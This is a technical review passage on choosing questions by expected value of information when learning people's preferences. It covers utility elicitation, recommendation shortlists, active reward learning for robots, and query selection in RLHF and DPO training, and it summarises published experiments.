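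The decision model had 108 outcomes. The standard way to measure someone's utility for an outcome is to offer them a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the person is indifferent when p is 0.7, the outcome has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An interviewer normally varies p until the person's answer changes, then starts again with the next outcome. Few people would have the patience to do this for all 108 outcomes.

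In Chajewska and colleagues' method, each query tests one value of p. After each answer, the method updates the posterior and selects the outcome and value of p with the highest EVOI for the next query. When the utilities of different outcomes are independent, they prove that the best value of p is always one at which two plans are equally good. For example, let u be a woman's utility for some outcome, and suppose that testing has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.3u and not testing has 0.6 + 0.1u. The two are equal when u is 0.5. If every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely, asking whether u is above 0.5 has an EVOI of 0.025, while asking whether it is above 0.8 has an EVOI of 0.016.

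They tested the method on utilities that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study. In each round they estimated the starting probabilities from four-fifths of the women and simulated questioning the rest. The learner stopped when its expected loss from imperfect knowledge fell below a threshold. With a loose threshold, it needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average utility loss from following its advice instead of the best plan was 0.01 to 0.04. With a strict threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. Some women's losses were much larger than average, up to 0.28 under the loose threshold.

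The questions were also fairly easy to answer. On average, p was 0.21 away from the woman's indifference point, and people answer most reliably when p is far from that point. But the answers came from recorded utilities, so the test did not include the inconsistent answers that people often give to questions about gambles.

### Preferences that matter only together

Boutilier (2002) explains in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that a few questions can be enough, because the utility of an outcome that cannot occur in the situation at hand does not affect the decision.

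But a learner that values one question at a time can also ignore preferences that do matter, just as it never looks at either of the two hidden coins. Boutilier's example has six outcomes in a ring. The user rates two neighbouring outcomes about 0.95 each and the other four about 0.05, but the learner doesn't know which two the user likes. It can choose a gamble on any neighbouring pair, which gives one of the two outcomes at random, or a safe alternative worth 0.75.

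If the learner asks about one outcome and the user likes it, two pairs are still possible. The best gamble is then worth 0.95 if the learner guesses the right pair and 0.5 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.725, which is still below 0.75. A dislike leaves four possible pairs and even worse gambles. No single answer would change the learner's choice, so every question has an EVOI of zero. Yet two or three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and raise the expected utility from 0.75 to 0.95, and each would subtract only 0.02 from that utility.

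Boutilier's remedy is to estimate in advance how much each question is worth when more questions can follow it. On a problem with four outcomes, the estimates took over three hours to compute, and choosing a question then took a few hundredths of a second. In these preliminary results, the estimates were rough, and the learner frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

### Recommending and asking at once

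Most people would find it easier to pick a film from a short list than to think about gambles. Asking someone to pick from a list is a choice query, and the list can also serve as a recommendation. When an online shop displays three laptops, the customer may buy one, but the shop learns something about their preferences even if they only click on one.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that if people always pick the option they like best, the best shortlist of a given size to recommend is also the best choice query of that size. This holds even though a good recommendation includes options the customer will probably like, while a good question includes options whose choice will be informative. A longer paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020),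 gives the full theory and more experiments.

The theorem compares two values of a shortlist S. Its value as a recommendation is the expected utility of selection (EUS), which assumes that the user keeps whatever they pick:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(S)=\sum_{x\in S}P(x\text{ picked})\;\mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid x\text{ picked}]$$

As a query, its value is the expected posterior utility (EPU), which assumes that the learner sees the pick and then gives the user the best of all the available options:

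$$\mathrm{EPU}(S)=\sum_{x\in S}P(x\text{ picked})\;\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid x\text{ picked}]$$

Subtracting the expected utility of the best option now from EPU gives the query's EVOI. For the three films, the values are:

| Shortlist | EUS | EPU | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 8.5 | 10 | 3 |
| B and C | 8.5 | 10 | 3 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 3 |

All three pairs are equally good questions, but only the pair A and B is also the best recommendation. A romance fan choosing between A and C would have to settle for the comedy. When offered A and B, each user can pick their favorite film, so the service doesn't need to correct their choice.

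The proof works by improving a shortlist one option at a time:

1. A shortlist's EPU is at least as high as its EUS, because the learner can always let the user keep what they picked.
2. Take any shortlist S and replace each option with the best option for someone who picked it. Call the result S′. If S contains A and C, then A stays, because only horror fans pick it. C gives way to B, because only romance fans pick C and they would prefer B.
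3. The EPU of S is the value of giving each person the replacement that matches their pick. If they choose from S′ themselves, they can take that same replacement or something they like more. The EUS of S′ is therefore at least as high as the EPU of S.
4. Let S\* be the shortlist with the highest EUS. Then, for every S of the same size,

$$\mathrm{EPU}(S^*)\ge\mathrm{EUS}(S^*)\ge\mathrm{EUS}(S')\ge\mathrm{EPU}(S)$$

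No choice query of that size is better than S\*. The theorem applies to only one query at a time, so it does not solve Boutilier's ring problem. It also does not compare choice queries with other kinds of question.

In practice, the result still means that a recommender doesn't need a separate questioning phase, and users can stop whenever they see something they want. The recommender also never needs to ask about imaginary products, since step 2 turns any query that contains them into one that is at least as good and contains only real products.

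The best shortlist often leaves out the options that look best individually. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, half of the customers want only a fast laptop and half want only a long battery life. Two compromise laptops have the highest expected utility, 0.55 each, but a shortlist of both is worth only 0.6. The fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life are worth 0.525 each, but 1.0 together. The variety in this shortlist reflects what different customers might want. A rule based only on the distance between products might add variety that no customer cares about.

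### Finding the best shortlist

Shortlists are also easier to score by EUS than by EPU. To compute EPU, the learner must search all the available options for the best one after each possible pick. EUS only requires the value of the option picked. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, compared the computing times for two collections:

| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
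|---|---|---|
| Compute the EPU of every shortlist | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Compute the EUS of every shortlist | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Build a shortlist greedily | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

The greedy method starts with the best single option, then keeps adding whichever option raises EUS most. When people pick without mistakes, EUS has diminishing returns, so a greedy pair achieves at least 75% of the highest possible EUS. The guarantee falls towards 63% for longer shortlists. With the three films, the greedy method starts with C and then adds A or B, which gives an EUS of 8.5, compared with the highest possible EUS of 10.

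These percentages are of total utility, not of the gain from asking. In the film example, 75% of 10 is 7.5, only 0.5 more than the comedy is worth without a question. The guarantee is therefore weak whenever the best single option is already fairly good.

Query iteration starts with any shortlist and repeats the replacement in step 2 of the proof until the EUS stops rising. Starting from A and C, it reaches A and B in one step. It can also get stuck, for example when it starts with C alone, because the best replacement for C is C. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by starting with the best single option and adding the favourites of randomly drawn hypothetical users.

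### When people pick the wrong option

People don't always choose the option they like best, which makes a choice query less valuable, just as unreliable replies did in the dinner assistant example. If users choosing between A and B pick the worse film 10% of the time, the query's EVOI falls from 3 to 2. At an error rate of 30%, it falls to zero.

If mistakes are equally likely whatever the options are worth, the theorem still holds, but for shortlists of up to a given size rather than exactly that size, because a longer list can be worth less than a shorter one. At an error rate of 40%, for example, a shortlist of A and B is worth only 6, so the service should offer the comedy alone.

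In the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when choosing between options of similar value. The model extends to longer shortlists by making the probability of picking x proportional to $e^{\gamma u(x)}$, where a higher γ means more reliable choices. With γ = 1, almost nobody confuses A with B, because they differ by 10 for every user. But a horror fan, for whom A and C differ by 3, picks wrongly between them about 5% of the time. "A or B?" is now the better question, with an EVOI of 3.00 compared with 2.76 for "A or C?"

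The best shortlist is not always the best query under this model, but Viappiani and Boutilier prove that it falls short by no more than

$$\hat\Delta_k=\frac{1}{\gamma}\,W\!\left(\frac{k-1}{e}\right)$$

where k is the number of options and W is the Lambert function, the inverse of $xe^x$. This is 0.28/γ for two options, 0.46/γ for three and about 1.10/γ for ten. The loss is limited because people rarely make large mistakes, and small mistakes cost little. With two options, the worst case is a utility difference of 1.28/γ, where people choose wrongly 22% of the time.

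A small loss in utility can still be a large share of a query's value. In another of their examples, every utility lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 1, so people choose almost at random. This much noise leaves little to gain from any query, but the best shortlist, used as a query, has an EVOI of 0.005, only a quarter of the best query's 0.020.

### Tests with simulated users

Viappiani and Boutilier tested these methods on a database of 187 student flats, described by ten features such as rent, size and distance from the university. Each simulated user had random weights for the features. When the users made no mistakes and chose between two flats at a time, the greedy method did almost as well as an exact search and found the best flat after about 10 to 15 queries.

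They then added mistakes to the users' answers and showed three flats at a time. A user choosing between two flats that differ by 0.1 in utility would pick the worse one 12% of the time under low noise and 38% under high noise. The greedy method found the best flat after 5 queries with low noise and about 12 with high noise, while query iteration took 8 and 10. On a larger set of 506 houses with high noise, the greedy method occasionally settled on the wrong house. Query iteration performed well there, even though it has weaker guarantees.

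Showing the flats with the highest individual expected utilities worked poorly in the early rounds. When users made mistakes, the EUS of the greedy shortlist peaked at eight flats and then slowly declined, because each extra flat gave users another chance to pick badly.

Each test used only 20 to 30 simulated users, whose preferences were drawn from the same probabilities that the learner started with. Real users would not match the learner's assumptions so well. Viappiani and Boutilier also acknowledge that people often form their preferences while choosing, so a query may change the preferences it is meant to measure. Even so, the method has spread beyond shopping, and a system called APRIL adapts it to comparisons between robot behaviours.

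### When the options change

Because EVOI ignores preferences that don't affect the current decision, the answers it collects may be of little use for a different decision. Suppose the film service has no subtitled films, so it never asks whether a user minds subtitles. It then adds a subtitled thriller, worth 12 to the half of users who like subtitles and 0 to the rest. For a known horror fan, the thriller has an expected utility of 6 and film A is worth 10. Asking about subtitles would raise the expected utility from 10 to 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11, so the question is now worth 1.

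If the user is still available, the service loses nothing by waiting until the thriller arrives to ask. The problem is more serious when people answer once and their answers have to last, as when they label examples for a reward model (a model trained on human judgements to score behaviour or text). The learner should then add up a question's value over all the decisions it expects to make:

$$V(q)=\sum_{m} n_m\,\mathrm{EVOI}_m(q)$$

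Here n_m is the expected number of times that decision m will come up. If the service expects to choose between film A and the thriller for this user three times, the subtitles question is worth 3 in total. Boutilier notes that the method extends easily to several decision situations, but somebody still has to forecast the decisions. If nobody can, a broader measure such as expected information gain is safer.

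Answers carry over better to new options when the learner models the reasons behind a choice. For example, a learner that has estimated how much a student cares about rent and distance can score a flat it has never seen. But one choice can have several explanations. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* gives the example of someone who installs solar panels, who may do so to help the environment, to save money, for both reasons or for neither. They want the panels whatever the reason, but the reason could determine whether they support a green policy that raises their bills.

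The same paper therefore combined people's choices with their written explanations. It used a survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policy options and 876 of them explained at least one choice. Accounting for explanations that conflicted with the choices gave better estimates of what each person valued. But choosing whom to query by the size of that conflict did not substantially improve on standard selection rules.

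### Preferences the learner has ruled out

A learner never asks about a preference to which it gives zero probability, because under Bayes' rule that probability stays at zero whatever the person says. Boutilier points out that asking whether a utility is above a threshold has no value if the threshold lies outside the range the learner considers possible, since neither answer would change its beliefs.

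Suppose a film recommendation service models every user as either a horror fan or a romance fan. A comedy fan uses it, for whom films A, B and C are worth 0, 2 and 9. The service asks "A or B?" and the user picks B. The service then assigns probability 1 to the user being a romance fan, so it asks nothing more and recommends B, which is worth 2 to the user, instead of C, which is worth 9.

A small probability is enough to prevent this. If the service starts with a 5% probability that the user is a comedy fan and splits the rest equally, that probability rises to 9.5% after the user picks B. Asking "B or C?" now has an EVOI of 0.67, because a comedy fan would gain 7 from the correction. A learner should therefore leave some probability for kinds of people its designers did not think of, but it can do so only for preferences its utility model can represent.

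Another approach avoids probabilities. The learner keeps every utility function that is consistent with the answers and chooses the shortlist with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most a user could lose by having to choose from the shortlist instead of from everything available. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best shortlist is again a best query, if queries are judged by the worst-case regret that remains after the answer. In their tests with flats, shown three at a time, the learner had usually found the best flat after about 25 queries but needed about 35 to prove that it was the best. This approach gives unlikely preferences as much weight as likely ones, and it still requires a list of possible utility functions. A single wrong answer can also rule out the user's true utility function.

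### Who sets the scale

Averaging over possible users requires a common scale for their utilities, and their choices don't provide one. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices, even between gambles. But if the service multiplies only the horror fan's utilities by ten, the expected utility of film A rises to 50, compared with 38.5 for C and 5 for B. If it couldn't ask any questions, it would then recommend film A to everyone. Boutilier (2003) concluded that decisions based on such averages are sensitive to how each utility function is represented.

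Chajewska and colleagues set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. This makes the averages possible by assuming that the difference between best and worst matters equally to everyone. In an earlier paper, Boutilier suggests that readers troubled by the problem can think of utility as money. That provides a common unit but gives more weight to people who can afford to pay more.

The choice of scale matters more when a decision affects people who disagree. In the Dutch energy survey, 45 citizens helped develop the six policy options before others divided points among them. A learner could use EVOI to decide which residents to question further, but only after someone has decided which policies to consider and how to weigh one resident's gain against another's loss.

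## How has the criterion been used to teach agents what people want?

A film service recommends one item from a list, but a robot has to choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it may meet. With 20 situations and four possible actions in each, there are more than a trillion policies. A question about someone's preferences has value only if some answer would change which policy is best:

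$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi)\mid y]\Big]-\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi)]$$

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the total reward it collects. Finding each maximum is a planning problem that may take hours of training, and the learner must solve a new one for every possible answer to every candidate query.

The value of a question also depends on what the agent can avoid. Suppose every route for an office delivery robot goes through the lobby and then along either a carpeted or a tiled corridor. Asking how much people mind the robot in the lobby is worth nothing, however uncertain the answer is, because the robot has to go through the lobby anyway. A question about the carpet may be worth a lot, since the answer could change which corridor the robot takes.

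### APRIL

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) avoided much of this planning by valuing one new behaviour at a time. They had swarms of robots in mind, where an expert can often tell which of two behaviours is better but can neither demonstrate a good one nor write a formula for it. The agent performs a behaviour, the expert compares it with the best one so far, and the agent uses the answer to decide what to try next.

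The score comes from expected utility of selection, the value of a shortlist to someone who keeps whatever they pick. The shortlist here contains the new behaviour u and the best so far, u\*:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(w\cdot u,\;w\cdot u^{*})\big]$$

The agent groups similar sensor and motor readings into kinds of situation. The list u gives the share of time the agent spends in each kind, and w gives the unknown worth of each.

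Suppose the best behaviour so far is worth 5. A cautious variation is certain to be worth 6, and a bold one is equally likely to be worth 10 or −2. The bold one has the lower expected utility, 4 compared with 6, but its score is higher, at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, because the expert can keep the old behaviour if the new one turns out badly. The score does not include any harm the robot does while demonstrating, which is a serious omission for a real robot.

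Averaging over every plausible w takes too long when there are many kinds of situation, so APRIL uses only two values of w. One fits the past rankings plus the answer "better", and the other fits them plus the answer "worse". APRIL weights the two by a rough estimate of each answer's probability. In an artificial test with 1,000 candidates, this shortcut gave results close to those from 10,000 sampled values of w, though they became less close as the number of weights in w rose from 10 to 100.

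Akrour and colleagues then tried two standard problems. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In a simulated cancer treatment, the agent sets a drug dose for each of 12 months, and the better treatment leaves the lower total of tumour size and toxicity. A small neural network with 37 adjustable parameters controlled the car, and another with 397 set the doses.

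APRIL was compared with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration. Averaged over 101 runs, APRIL matched it after 15 rankings on both mountain car and the cancer problem. Inverse reinforcement learning took about seven rounds on mountain car and two on the cancer problem, but it started with a demonstration of good behaviour, while APRIL received one "better" or "worse" judgement per round. A general-purpose optimiser did not catch up on either problem.

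A program supplied all the rankings without error. The tests on the two problems also didn't include a version of APRIL that chose its behaviours at random, so the results show that a few rankings can be enough, but not how much the selection rule contributed.

### Paying to see the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) studies a version in which the agent still earns a reward for every action but must give up a fixed amount of reward to see how large it was.

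An ideal agent would ask to see the reward whenever the long-run value of seeing it exceeded the cost. One-step EVOI is a poor guide to that value, even when the agent only chooses repeatedly between two options. Suppose one treatment is known to succeed 60% of the time, and a new one has succeeded in 5 of 10 trials. If the learner uses the share of successes as its estimate, one more success raises the new treatment to 55%, two raise it to 58%, and three raise it to 62%, which would change the choice. No single result would do so, so one-step EVOI is zero and the learner stops asking to see results.

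Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how many observations it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best. Their formula gives three in this example. The agent keeps paying while

$$c\,\hat m<\alpha\,\hat R$$

where c is the cost of an observation, m̂ is the estimated number needed, R̂ is the expected loss from settling on the current favourite for good, and α is a constant to tune. If a success is worth 1, an observation costs 2 and 10,000 patients remain, three observations cost 6, while settling now has an expected loss of about 235. The agent should clearly keep looking. In simulations over 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative but held up better when the cost changed.

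Krueger and colleagues also tested agents that move between states. In one environment, a long corridor ends in a fork, and only the rewards beyond the fork are worth observing. Rules that estimated the value of information for each state did best there because they ignored the corridor. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the same rules observed rewards too often, and a simpler method that observed every state equally often did better. The researchers warn against treating these small tests as a rigorous evaluation.

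Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, explain why ordinary exploration methods fail here. Many guess the rewards and then act as though the guess were true, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to check it and never learns anything.

An alternative is to simulate possible futures, including the answers the agent might request. A first version still asked too rarely because the simulated agent received answers but did not use them, so they appeared to have no value. When the simulated agent could learn from its answers, the method performed nearly as well as possible on small problems. On larger ones, it outperformed a standard learner with added rules for when to ask.

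### Disagreement as a substitute

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues moved from small test problems to Atari games and simulated robots with many joints. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained to earn the reward the network predicted. This approach later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of the next section.

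"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained three reward predictors on different resamples of people's answers. For each query needed, it drew ten candidate pairs of clips, then sent people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. The paper called this "a crude approximation" and named expected value of information (EVOI) as the ideal, citing APRIL and Krueger and colleagues, but left it to future work. Exact EVOI would have required retraining the agent for each possible answer to each candidate pair, and a single training run on an Atari game took about a day.

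The agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Results were more mixed on the Atari games, which used 5,500 human comparisons each.

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated answers, to find out what each part contributed. One version kept the three predictors but chose clips at random. On some tasks, this worked better than choosing clips by how much the predictors disagreed. The paper plots the results for each task, but its text does not name the tasks where this happened.

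The timing of queries made a clearer difference. When all the queries came at the start of training, some agents learned strange behaviour. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. As a policy changes, the agent reaches new situations, and early answers may reveal nothing about them. The value of a query therefore depends on what the agent is currently learning to do, which disagreement between predictors measures only indirectly.

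Christiano and colleagues also questioned how much more money could be saved by using fewer labels. Five thousand labels took about five hours of human time, or about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one run cost about 25 dollars. A selection rule that halved the labels but doubled the computing would have raised the total cost.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared selection rules for agents that learn only from recorded behaviour. They estimated uncertainty either with several reward networks, as Christiano and colleagues did, or with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to produce varied predictions. The table shows scores on the five main tasks, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is that of a policy trained on the true reward. Each score is the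 average of three runs with simulated answers.

| Task | Random choice | Several networks, disagreement | Several networks, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
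| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Shin and colleagues write that choosing queries by disagreement between networks worked better than random choice on all five tasks, but their figures show this for only four. Both dropout methods did worse than random choice on at least four tasks. How a learner represents its uncertainty can therefore matter more than the score it computes from that uncertainty.

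Before running these tests, Shin and colleagues had to discard many standard benchmarks because agents did about as well when every reward was zero or the same constant. With one set of recordings of the running robot, the final score was 4,096 with the true reward and 3,984 with a constant one. In such a task, even a perfect answer about the reward would hardly change the agent's behaviour, so no query can be worth much and comparing selection rules would mean little.

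### Questions people can answer

Many robot studies before 2019 chose queries by volume removal, which aims to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that this goal has a strange optimum. For a query with possible answers q, the volume-removal score works out to

$$1-\sum_{q}P(q)^2$$

where P(q) is the robot's current probability for each answer. The score is highest when the answers are equally likely, whatever the reason. Two identical movements achieve this perfectly, since people can only guess between them. Volume removal is thus a form of uncertainty sampling applied to the answer, and it fails in the same way, by seeking out noise.

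For example, suppose a robot is unsure whether its user prefers movement A or B and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. The Bradley-Terry model then gives these scores:

| Difference in reward between A and B | Chance that the user picks the better one | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.5 | 0.007 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.72 bits |

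Information gain, computed like the BALD score, favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently. For example, a robot learning how fast someone wants it to move should not ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

In four simulated tasks, each with 100 simulated users, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning of the reward than choosing them by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people for a driving task and a throwing task on screen, and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two on-screen tasks, they also saw the final behaviour from each method and preferred the behaviour learned with information gain. None of the participants answered randomly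 chosen questions, and in the simulations information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions.

The robot stops asking questions when no question's expected information exceeds its cost. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal for maximising information minus cost. They reason that answers overlap, so a set of questions cannot provide more information than the sum of their separate scores.

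The proof applies to a list of questions fixed in advance, but a robot that chooses each question after hearing the last answer can sometimes do better. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a user owns fragile ornaments, and each question carries a penalty equivalent to 0.5 bits. Asking whether the user owns any provides an expected 0.47 bits. If the answer is "yes", ten more questions about handling the ornaments might provide 1 bit each, for a net gain of 5 bits. Asked first, each of these would provide only 0.29 bits, because without ornaments the answer is always "no". Every question therefore provides less than 0.5 bits at the start, so the robot asks nothing. But asking about ownership first and continuing only after a "yes" has an expected net gain of −0.03 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.47 bits. The rule can therefore stop too early, as one-step EVOI does with the two coins.

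### When to interrupt

The methods so far mostly learn a person's preferences before the robot starts work. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) instead had the robot ask while working, and used EVOI to decide when to interrupt and what to ask.

They moved most of the planning to an earlier stage. Before meeting the user, the robot trains on many versions of its task, such as driving for people with different preferences about speed and lanes. For each version ω it learns a Q-function, Q(s, a; ω), which gives the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The robot can then value a question without any further training:

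$$\mathrm{EVOI}=\sum_{i}P(i)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a;\omega)\mid i]-\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a;\omega)]$$

where i is the person's choice between two actions. The robot asks the best question if its EVOI is above a fixed threshold. (The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum separately for each ω before averaging, which would make every question worth zero. The version here follows the paper's explanation.)

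Suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one. An impatient passenger values overtaking at 10 and slowing down at 5, while a cautious passenger values overtaking at 2 and slowing down at 8. If both kinds of passenger are equally likely, the better action without asking is to slow down, which is worth 6.5 on average. A reliable answer raises the expected value to 9, so the question is worth 2.5. On an empty road, the same action would suit both passengers, so the question would be worth nothing.

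Myers and colleagues point out two errors in this calculation, both of which come from looking only one step ahead. Averaging Q-values is too optimistic because it assumes that after the current action the robot will behave perfectly for the true task, as if it would by then know which task that is. The calculation is also too pessimistic because it values each question as if the robot could ask no others during the same run.

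Both errors appear when a robot has to take a parcel to one of two rooms at the end of a corridor without knowing which is right. The right room is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. In the corridor, going forward has a Q-value of 10 whichever room is right, so the robot expects 10 and asking seems worthless. Yet if it never asked, it would choose the right room only half the time and average 5. At the fork, each turn is worth 5 on average and a reliable answer raises that to 10, so the robot asks there. The earlier estimate of 10 was justified because the robot could ask later, but the calculation had ignored that option.

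Myers and colleagues suggest that the errors may offset each other in this way. The method worked well in their tests, but they leave a theoretical analysis to future work. The argument depends on someone being available at the fork. The method also assumes an immediate answer, which they acknowledge is a problem for city driving.

In their user study, 22 people supervised a simulated car on a busy motorway, with five drives per method. One alternative asked when it was most uncertain about the value of its best action, and the other asked at random moments. The ratings are out of 7:

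| Measure | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated at consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Rating for asking at important moments | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Rating for driving as the person wanted | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

EVOI had the best average on every measure. People rated it significantly higher than random questioning, but only one of their five ratings, for asking at important moments, was significantly higher than for the uncertainty rule.

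In a simulated grid where an agent had to find an unknown goal, the uncertainty rule did worse than asking at random. The agent was unsure of the goal almost everywhere but could reach any goal about as easily as any other, so its uncertainty about values poorly predicted where it had to choose a direction. It sometimes failed to ask when it reached a place where it needed to.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

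Information gain about a reward function can waste questions too, because many reward functions, including any that differ only in scale, lead to the same behaviour. In 2024, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, proposed learning the reward only as precisely as the behaviour requires. Their rule picks the query that maximises

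$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid q}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]$$

Here w and w′ are independent draws from the posterior after answer q, and f measures how alike the two reward functions are in their effects, for example whether they rank a set of movements the same way. Once all plausible reward functions are alike in this sense, no further question can raise the score, even if the robot still doesn't know the exact weights.

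An earlier method, maximum regret, was more closely tied to the robot's actual decision. It searches for two plausible reward functions whose best behaviours would each do badly under the other, and the person then chooses between those behaviours. This requires finding the best behaviour for every reward function considered, which Ellis and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their method instead requires someone to choose f, and a poor choice could make two reward functions look alike when they would lead the robot to act differently.

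The tests required the learned reward to work in a new setting. In one, a simulated robot arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon, and a different model of arm then used that reward. In another, the learner asked about the quality of comments on a veterinary forum, then had to predict preferences on a philosophy forum. With f designed for the new setting, the method beat information gain in all three experiments, by up to 85%. A program gave all the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward.

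Learning a reward much more accurately can improve the resulting policy only slightly. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), a robot study, designs the surroundings in which people compare behaviours so that each comparison provides more information. It reports that, with ten simulated users, the error in the learned reward was 84% lower than the best alternative's in a grid world and 97% lower on street maps, but the accuracy of the resulting policy rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

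Sometimes, though, a robot should learn more about the reward than its current task requires. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a reward function for an assistant that buys flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. The best of her test flights is a daytime nonstop for 7 dollars, and the assistant finds it even though she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Later it buys her a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

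A question about overnight travel would have an EVOI of zero if the assistant counted only the choice among the test flights, but a positive EVOI if it also counted flights that Alice might see later. Mindermann and colleagues instead ask the designer to choose from small sets of reward functions, selected for how much information the answer should give about the true reward. One such choice reveals whether Alice prefers a 6-dollar overnight flight to an 8-dollar daytime one, though she would buy neither in the test. In simulations with a million possible reward functions and 20 queries, queries selected this way led to much better choices in new environments than random queries did.

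### Robots in 2026

Information gain is still the usual standard in robot studies from 2026, but researchers have found new problems with it. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated robot learned which outcomes a person prefers. The learner needed 958 random queries to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%, compared with 563 queries chosen by information gain and 413 chosen by a rule called boundary lookahead. This rule concentrates on outcomes near the boundary between what the learner predicts the person would and would not prefer. When outcomes have many dimensions, information gain can lead the learner to query remote regions where it has almost no data and its hypotheses disagree simply because each is extrapolating. BALD has the same weakness in large pools of unusual examples.

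Another remedy is to change the response model. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot sets the attention weights in advance, assuming that people will attend to the features whose rewards are still unclear. Information gain then automatically favours movements that differ in those features. If people attend to something else, the robot will misread their answers.

Language-based assistants can sometimes calculate the value of a question more directly. The system from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues considers only a short list of proposed actions, so it doesn't have to search every policy. It still uses a one-step rule, which assumes that the system will act as soon as it gets the answer.

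People also judge a robot by what they see it do. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that information gain favours behaviours that look different but have equal reward under the robot's current estimate. A user may therefore see no improvement from one question to the next, even as the estimate becomes more accurate. APRIL is less prone to this because its score favours behaviours that might be better than the best so far.

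## Does choosing the queries save human labels when language models are trained?

Developers who train a language model on human preferences choose prompts, which are the requests the model will answer, and a pair of responses to each prompt for a person to compare. In the usual form of RLHF, the comparisons train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

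When developers collect the comparisons also matters. In offline training, they collect them all at the start, using responses from the original model. In online training, they collect them in small batches, using responses from the current version of the model.

Experiments from 2026 give mixed results on how much choosing queries carefully helps. One method matched offline RLHF with a tenth of the labels, but part of that reduction came from training online. Another method took twenty times as long per round as choosing queries at random and did no better.

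### Too many models to train

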